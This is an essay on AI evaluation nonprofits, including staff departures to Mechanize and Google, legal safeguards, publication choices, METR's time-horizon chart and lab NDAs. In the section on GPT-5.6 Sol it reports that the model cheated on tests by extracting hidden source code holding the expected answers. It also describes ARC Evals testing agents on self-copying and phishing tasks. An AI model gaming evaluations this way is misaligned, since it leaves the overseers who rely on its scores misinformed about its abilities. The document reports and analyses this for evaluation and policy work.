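Mechanize says it builds RL environments and sells them to "the leading AI labs", without naming any. It doesn't train models itself. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), one engineer takes about a week to make each task, and most of the effort goes into making the scoring fair and hard to cheat. At that rate, 20 engineers would make about 1,000 tasks a year, compared with 170 in METR's original suite.

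Anthropic was the only Mechanize customer that reporters named in the company's first year. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the two companies were already working together. Both companies declined to comment. Mechanize was then offering engineers up to $500,000 a year.

It also makes public tests. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that imitates the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. 凤凰网's Chinese report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) says the company thinks existing public tests sometimes overstate or understate how well models can program. METR and Epoch AI could have made the same complaint and built a similar test.

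In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. The license would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling to Google's rivals. By September Google had completed the hiring deal, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a later Business Insider report. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. They work mainly on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on vast amounts of text and its final adjustments. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

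So a co-founder of a nonprofit that measures AI was helping to build AI at a leading laboratory about 16 months after he announced his company. Nobody has published a measurement of whether this changed the pace of progress. The $1.5 billion price of the Google deal shows what a buyer hoped for, but it is hard to interpret because it could include license fees, salaries and payments to investors.

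Laboratories would have bought training environments even if Mechanize didn't exist. An Epoch AI newsletter cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a single year, and Mechanize competes with much larger suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge. Mechanize's selling point is quality, so its effect on AI progress depends largely on how much better its tasks are than the ones laboratories would have bought instead. A laboratory could measure the difference by training one copy of a model on Mechanize's tasks and another on a rival's, but outsiders can't run that test.

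The Google deal may affect competition between the leading laboratories more than the speed of AI progress. Google's models had fallen behind on coding. If the new staff help Google catch up, the world's most capable model may be no better than before, but the leading laboratories will be closer together. Judging by the race models, a narrow gap can be dangerous.

### What a departing forecaster takes

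| What leaves | At Epoch AI | How far an employer can control it |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Finding what models can't do and scoring it fairly | Not at all |
| Unpublished data | Private client reports, unreleased figures | Largely |
| Benchmark designs | Pilot tests of software engineering and remote work | The problems and code, but hardly the idea |
| Contacts | Staff at laboratories and investment firms | Very little |
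| Reputation | Being known as a co-founder of Epoch AI | Only through what it says in public |

General skill probably matters most. According to The Next Web, Google was paying for the judgment to find where the best coding models fail and to build fair tests around those failures. People who make benchmarks practice this every day. An employer can't take the skill back when they leave, so an organization that hires good evaluators should weigh the risk of losing them to an AI lab when deciding whether to do the work.

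Benchmark designs are the least clear item in the table. Before the founders left, Epoch AI had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are very close to what Mechanize set out to sell. Some critics presumed that the company was using Epoch AI's tests, and Oliver Habryka asked whether it would have to pay for them. No public evidence shows that it used any. But the founders could have learned from those pilots which kinds of task work well, even if they took no files with them.

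### Hiring people who agree

After the announcement, some effective altruists suggested that organizations hire people who share their values. This might have kept out Mechanize's founders, but it would make a forecasting organization worse at forecasting.

Averaging forecasts, like voting, helps less when everyone makes the same mistakes. If each of $n$ forecasters has a typical error of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

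$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If ten people think fairly independently, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of their average is about 0.53 times that of one person. If they all have the same outlook and the correlation is 0.7, the figure rises to 0.85, which is about 60% larger. Hiring more people with that outlook barely helps, because even with an unlimited number of them the figure would be 0.84.

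Screening also fails when people change their minds. Sevilla became more skeptical of AI risk while running Epoch AI, so an interview in 2022 couldn't have revealed his later view. And applicants will learn which opinions to express to get the job.

An organization can instead ask employees to agree on conduct. A new employee can believe that AI should advance as fast as possible and still promise to keep test problems secret, report any talks with a laboratory and follow the organization's rules about which projects to refuse. METR needs a little more, because its staff must want to find any dangers that exist, but even it benefits from someone who doubts that a particular danger is real.

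### Ownership and licensing

Contracts that protect specific property reduce dissent much less, because they apply equally to every employee. In the United States, employers generally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, including test problems and code. Copyright doesn't cover the underlying idea, though, so a former employee may write new problems of the same type.

Trade-secret law can protect unpublished data and methods if the secrecy gives them commercial value and the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep them secret. An organization therefore has to decide in advance what is confidential, limit who can open it, and keep a record. Published work gets no such protection, and Epoch AI publishes most of its work. Staff contracts should list what is secret, because a vague promise of confidentiality might deter staff from criticizing their employer.

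Sevilla has committed Epoch AI to owning its future benchmarks, which it did not do with FrontierMath. Owning them lets Epoch decide whether to license them to staff who leave. Epoch says that when staff want to make money from work they did there, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", but that its mission takes priority. Sevilla didn't say whether Mechanize had bought anything.

Charging a fair price stops departing staff from getting a nonprofit's work for free. It doesn't reduce acceleration, because a start-up that pays $500,000 for a set of tasks can train models with it just as well as one that pays nothing. An organization worried about acceleration has to restrict how the material is used or refuse to sell it. If it sells, it should also bar the buyer from transferring the license, since the material could otherwise end up at a company like Google a year later.

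Licensing could distort the work as well. Staff who expect to buy their projects when they leave have a reason to choose projects with commercial value, and a director may find it hard to bargain with friends. It would help if an outsider valued the project and board members with no stake in the new company made the decision. The nonprofit should take cash instead of shares, because shares would let it profit if the start-up succeeded in speeding AI up.

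### Cooling-off periods

A more direct safeguard would bar evaluators from joining or supplying a laboratory for a period after they leave, such as six months. California, where METR and Mechanize have their offices, makes this almost impossible. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from a lawful profession or business, with narrow exceptions, such as for someone selling a company. Since 2024, the state has treated these terms as void even if the employee signed them elsewhere, and an employer breaks the law by putting one in a contract. A condition that former employees forfeit severance pay if they join a laboratory would probably be void too.

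California courts have also refused to block someone from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets. The former employer has to show that the person misused the secrets or threatened to.

An employer has more power over staff before they leave than after. It can require them to disclose plans for a competing or conflicting business, take them off sensitive projects, and end their access to unpublished data. It can also pay them through a notice period without giving them new work, though most American employees can resign without notice. Besiroglu and Erdil's extra month at Epoch AI was the obvious time to apply such rules, but it isn't publicly known whether Epoch restricted their access.

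Some other states and countries enforce reasonable cooling-off periods. After six months, the unpublished figures a former employee knows could be out of date, but their skills would remain useful. A ban on joining laboratories but not safety groups would punish one side of the debate about AI, while a ban on all related work would also have delayed Apollo Research. A cooling-off period might also deter good applicants, who could avoid it by going straight to a laboratory.

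### Donors and public statements

A donor can make a grant conditional on safeguards that the law allows employers to use, such as ownership of benchmarks, limits on access, and a yearly count of where former staff went. The count should include people who joined safety groups, governments and universities, so that readers don't assume one famous start-up is typical.

A donor would be wrong to demand money back whenever a staff member joins an AI laboratory. The organization would then avoid hiring anyone who might want to leave, starting with people who doubt that AI is dangerous. This would have the same effect as hiring for shared views, and the director could say that the donor required it.

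Public statements are the easiest safeguard, and Epoch AI handled its response to Mechanize poorly. It reposted the company's announcement and wished the founders luck, which critics took as a quiet endorsement, and it didn't immediately answer Fortune's questions. Sevilla's later statement that Epoch AI is "not a company incubator" would have been more useful on the first day.

A good public statement about departures would include when each person is leaving, when they lose access to unpublished work, what the new company has licensed and for how much, and whether the organization or its directors have invested in it. The organization should use the same form for someone who leaves to work on safety. The statement needn't praise or condemn the new venture, because employees who expect public criticism for leaving will learn to hide their opinions and plans.

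## Deciding what to publish, when and in what form

Publishing gives information to every laboratory at once and can't be undone, whereas an employee who leaves takes what she knows to only one. An organization has options beyond publishing everything or staying silent, and the table lists them from most to least open.

| Choice | Harm it reduces | Who loses most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data and tasks | None | Nobody at first, though scores may later become meaningless | SWE-bench |
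| Results without tasks | Developers training on the test | Researchers who want to check the tasks | FrontierMath |
| Aggregated results | Rivals copying what worked, and racing if the figures hide who is ahead | Anyone who has to judge one model or explain a trend | METR's growth rate for Anthropic |
| Delayed release | Rivals' and engineers' head start | Legislators who vote before the release | The AI Security Institute's cyber estimate, made in February 2026 and published in May |
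| Private briefing | Investment, recruitment and racing prompted by publicity | Voters, opposition politicians and most foreign governments | The institute's first two years of testing |
| No release | All of these | Everyone outside the organization | Material that Epoch dropped or cut in its early days |

An organization can set different rules for releasing each part of a finding. It could publish a model's score today, show the test problems to a few reviewers, and never release the software that helped the model do well. It also needs to choose restrictions that address the harm it is worried about. Keeping test problems secret makes them harder to train on, but investors can still react to the published score.

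### What ARC Evals held back in 2023

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. It tested them on 12 tasks, ranging from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign.

ARC Evals invited researchers working on safety evaluations to request the transcripts and agent details missing from the published report, and planned to share some of this material with AI laboratories and policymakers. The restriction therefore fell mainly on start-ups, hobbyists and the public. That makes sense if the worry is another program like Auto-GPT, but it does much less to slow the leading laboratories, which were among the planned recipients.

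The missing details may not have been worth much either. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider wrote a new agent and reproduced results from the report. This helped anyone who wanted independent confirmation, but it also means a competent programmer could build such an agent without the transcripts.

ARC Evals said it might publish the rest once the risk was clearly minimal, or once further analysis had made it confident enough. It didn't set a date to review the decision, and without one, a temporary restriction can become permanent because the staff have moved on to other work.

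### How people misread METR's chart

The form of a publication matters as much as its contents, because many people will see only a picture of it. In January 2026 Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote a note for METR about mistakes he often saw.

A five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, and the AI system usually finishes them much faster. Many readers think it means that the system can work alone for five hours. Sequoia Capital made this mistake in its essay when it described agents that could work "reliably" for about 30 minutes.

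A 50% success rate is more useful to some users than to others. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasts a developer who checks an agent's work and keeps the successes with a company that sends the output straight to customers, which might need a success rate of 95% to 99.9%. For the first section's made-up model with a one-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of only 36 seconds. Kwa warns that METR can't measure such figures, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

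The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model that manages five-hour software tasks might therefore manage only three- to eight-minute tasks on a screen.

METR's time-horizon estimates are less precise than some readers assume. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The chart is therefore a poor way to rank close competitors, and ranking them is the use most likely to encourage a race.

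Even the chart's vertical scale can mislead readers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Fithian suggests publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can see such problems.

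In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons people had estimated by extending METR's data were, at an 80% success rate, 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. METR didn't make those estimates, and the companies measured different tasks. But an executive who carelessly planned her staffing around the longer figures would have expected far too much of AI.

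METR is partly to blame when people overlook the caveats. *The latest AI scaling graph* blames social media posts for extending a finding about software to tasks in general, which the paper hadn't done. But Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's own summary describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". Anyone reading only that sentence could easily miss that the measure is based on a 50% success rate.

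### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Kwa has told MIT Technology Review that he expects hype to strip out the caveats. One answer is to publish a result that people can't quote without its caveat. METR (2026) did something close to this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

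| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It could have published only the first, which followed its standard method, and many people would have treated it as the answer.

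The three numbers were too unreliable to be much use to a minister, so METR also gave its judgment in words. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly better than the best existing models at software and research, and couldn't fully automate AI research.

At least some readers saw the caveat. The headline of eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) was about the scoring problem, and Newsroom America's headline about METR's November update likewise mentioned that AI lagged on judgment. These examples suggest that journalists will report a limitation when it is one of the main results. But two headlines don't refute Kwa, and an investor can still quote "over 270 hours" without the caveat.

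METR could apply the same idea to the chart by drawing a wide interval as a bar without a dot in the middle and showing the 80% horizon next to the 50% one. The chart would be less striking and fewer people would share it, which is a drawback for an organization trying to warn the public.

### Criticism of the tasks and human times

Better presentation won't help if the measurements are wrong. Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR overstates how long people need to complete them. In the original paper, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this finding its main result.

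His criticism of the human completion times is more serious. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and each task in the core set had only about three successful attempts. It paid testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most earned more by working slowly. On short tasks, they spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

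The usual defense is that errors in the task times shift every horizon equally, without changing the trend. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with task length, because an expert can save hours on a long task but only seconds on a short one.

Kwa says the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks eightfold and got the shortest right, three of those doublings would be false. By a rough calculation, progress would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 267 days instead of 207.

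So Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the chart, but his criticism is stronger for recent changes in pace. Kwa reports that a METR colleague warned that most of the longer tasks have only estimates of how long they take humans, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin also worries that models had seen some of the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the core set and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Openness made the scores less trustworthy, but it also let Witkin check for this problem, because METR had published its code and a description of the risk for each group. A compromise is to publish every human time and a sample of the tasks while keeping most tasks private.

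### Agreements with laboratories

An organization can't always decide for itself what to publish. Laboratories usually require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they show an evaluator anything private, and the terms vary widely.

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under NDAs that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. It has since asked people not to call those tests audits. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

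The terms for METR's November study of Anthropic were better. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, says that Anthropic could redact any private information but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew where the gaps were.

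An evaluator should ask for two more terms. The first is an end date for the secrecy, because a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. The second is permission to immediately report a serious danger to a named government agency. A laboratory may resist the second term, but without it an evaluator who finds such a danger may have to choose between keeping silent and breaking the contract.

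### What restraint costs

A developer knows how its own models perform even when an evaluator publishes nothing. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, and Anthropic's staff could see those models' results months before the public could. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one of these models had finished training in July, about four months before METR published.

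Outsiders also lose the chance to check the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. But partial data can still help. METR showed scores for the unreleased models under code names, and the forum user dprkay used them to redraw the graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). dprkay found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit quite well. METR estimated growth at about 1.9 times the rate before October 2025. The redactions still prevent outsiders from investigating what caused the speedup.

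Withholding results can also look partisan, especially if an organization publishes alarming results and holds back reassuring ones. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study came out, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A finding that its progress had doubled could frighten a legislator and attract an investor, so a suspicious reader could think the redactions hid an exaggeration of either the danger or the company's success. There is no evidence of either. An organization can protect itself by writing its release rules before it sees any results and by reporting each year how many findings it withheld and why.

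The opposing view is that openness about the most advanced systems helps other developers catch up. They can learn from internal results which line of research works, and use those results to raise money for it. If many outsiders can use an unreleased model, rivals may also get its answers and train their own models on them. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that redaction made METR's work harder to check, but according to ETV Bharat he wrote that revealing the causes of the speedup would worsen the risks METR worries about.

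Advocates of openness reply that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, and that foreign governments will learn the secrets by spying. They point out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress. They also think investors and people in the industry roughly know what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

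Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different information. McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods and much weaker for growth rates, though a rival can learn even from a growth rate that using AI for research is worthwhile. Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy, so outsiders should be wary of accepting its view of what to publish.

### A worked release decision

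Suppose a nonprofit that evaluates AI finds that a cheap change to training makes models much better at long tasks. Applying the change to a small, freely downloadable model costs $20,000 and raises the model's time horizon from one hour to three. The staff get a similar result with a second model.

Tripling a horizon takes about 11 months at the 2019–2025 pace, or a little over six if horizons double every four months. The discovery could save a laboratory at most that much time, and it may save none, because large laboratories may already use the method or find that it doesn't work on their models. But the public also needs to know something about the discovery, because a regulator who tested the downloadable model last month now has a safety report that understates what anyone with $20,000 can make it do.

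The director first limits access to the code and recruits five outside reviewers. Two have trained large models, one advises a legislature, one studies AI misuse, and one thinks worries about acceleration are exaggerated. Not all of them depend on the nonprofit's main funder. Each writes down an opinion before hearing the others', and the majority decides, which guards against the unilateralist's curse.

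The reviewers score the result and the method separately, using the earlier rule that adds 1 point for each month of warning policymakers get and subtracts 3 for each month's head start laboratories get. They think somebody else will publish the method in about six months. They guess that the result alone would save laboratories one month by showing that the search is worthwhile. If only a few officials hear about the result, the reviewers count six months' warning as two.

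| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish result and method | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| Publish the result only | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Brief officials privately | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing only the result scores highest, but by a small margin. If the announcement would save laboratories three months instead of one, the score for publishing only the result falls to −3 and the private briefing is better. If all the laboratories already know the method, publishing everything does no harm and scores +6. The most important task is therefore to estimate what the laboratories know, and it belongs to the two reviewers who have trained large models.

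To test how much the announcement reveals about the method, the director shows a draft to an engineer who hasn't seen the method and asks her to work it out. She does so in an afternoon, because the draft mentions which skill improved first. The director removes that sentence and tries again with a different engineer, who can't work out the method in a week.

The nonprofit then gives the British and American government testing bodies 30 days' notice. It tells them the result and offers to run the modified model on their safety tests, so they can update their reports without receiving the method. It sends the same notice to legislators from both main parties, so neither party can say the other was warned privately. It doesn't tell any laboratory early, because that would favor it over its competitors.

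In its public announcement, the nonprofit says that cheap extra training roughly tripled two small models' time horizons on software tasks, and that this may not apply to larger models or other work. It states the uncertainty in the same sentence as the estimate and doesn't provide a new data point for charts. It also says that it is withholding the method, names the reviewers, and gives the date of their next meeting, six months away.

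At that meeting, the reviewers check whether anyone else has published the method. If someone has, keeping it secret no longer serves a purpose, and the nonprofit releases its code and data so that others can test its claim. If nobody has, the reviewers estimate the harm again. The nonprofit then publishes the method unless at least three of the five reviewers vote to withhold it for another six months. If they do, they must publish their reasons.
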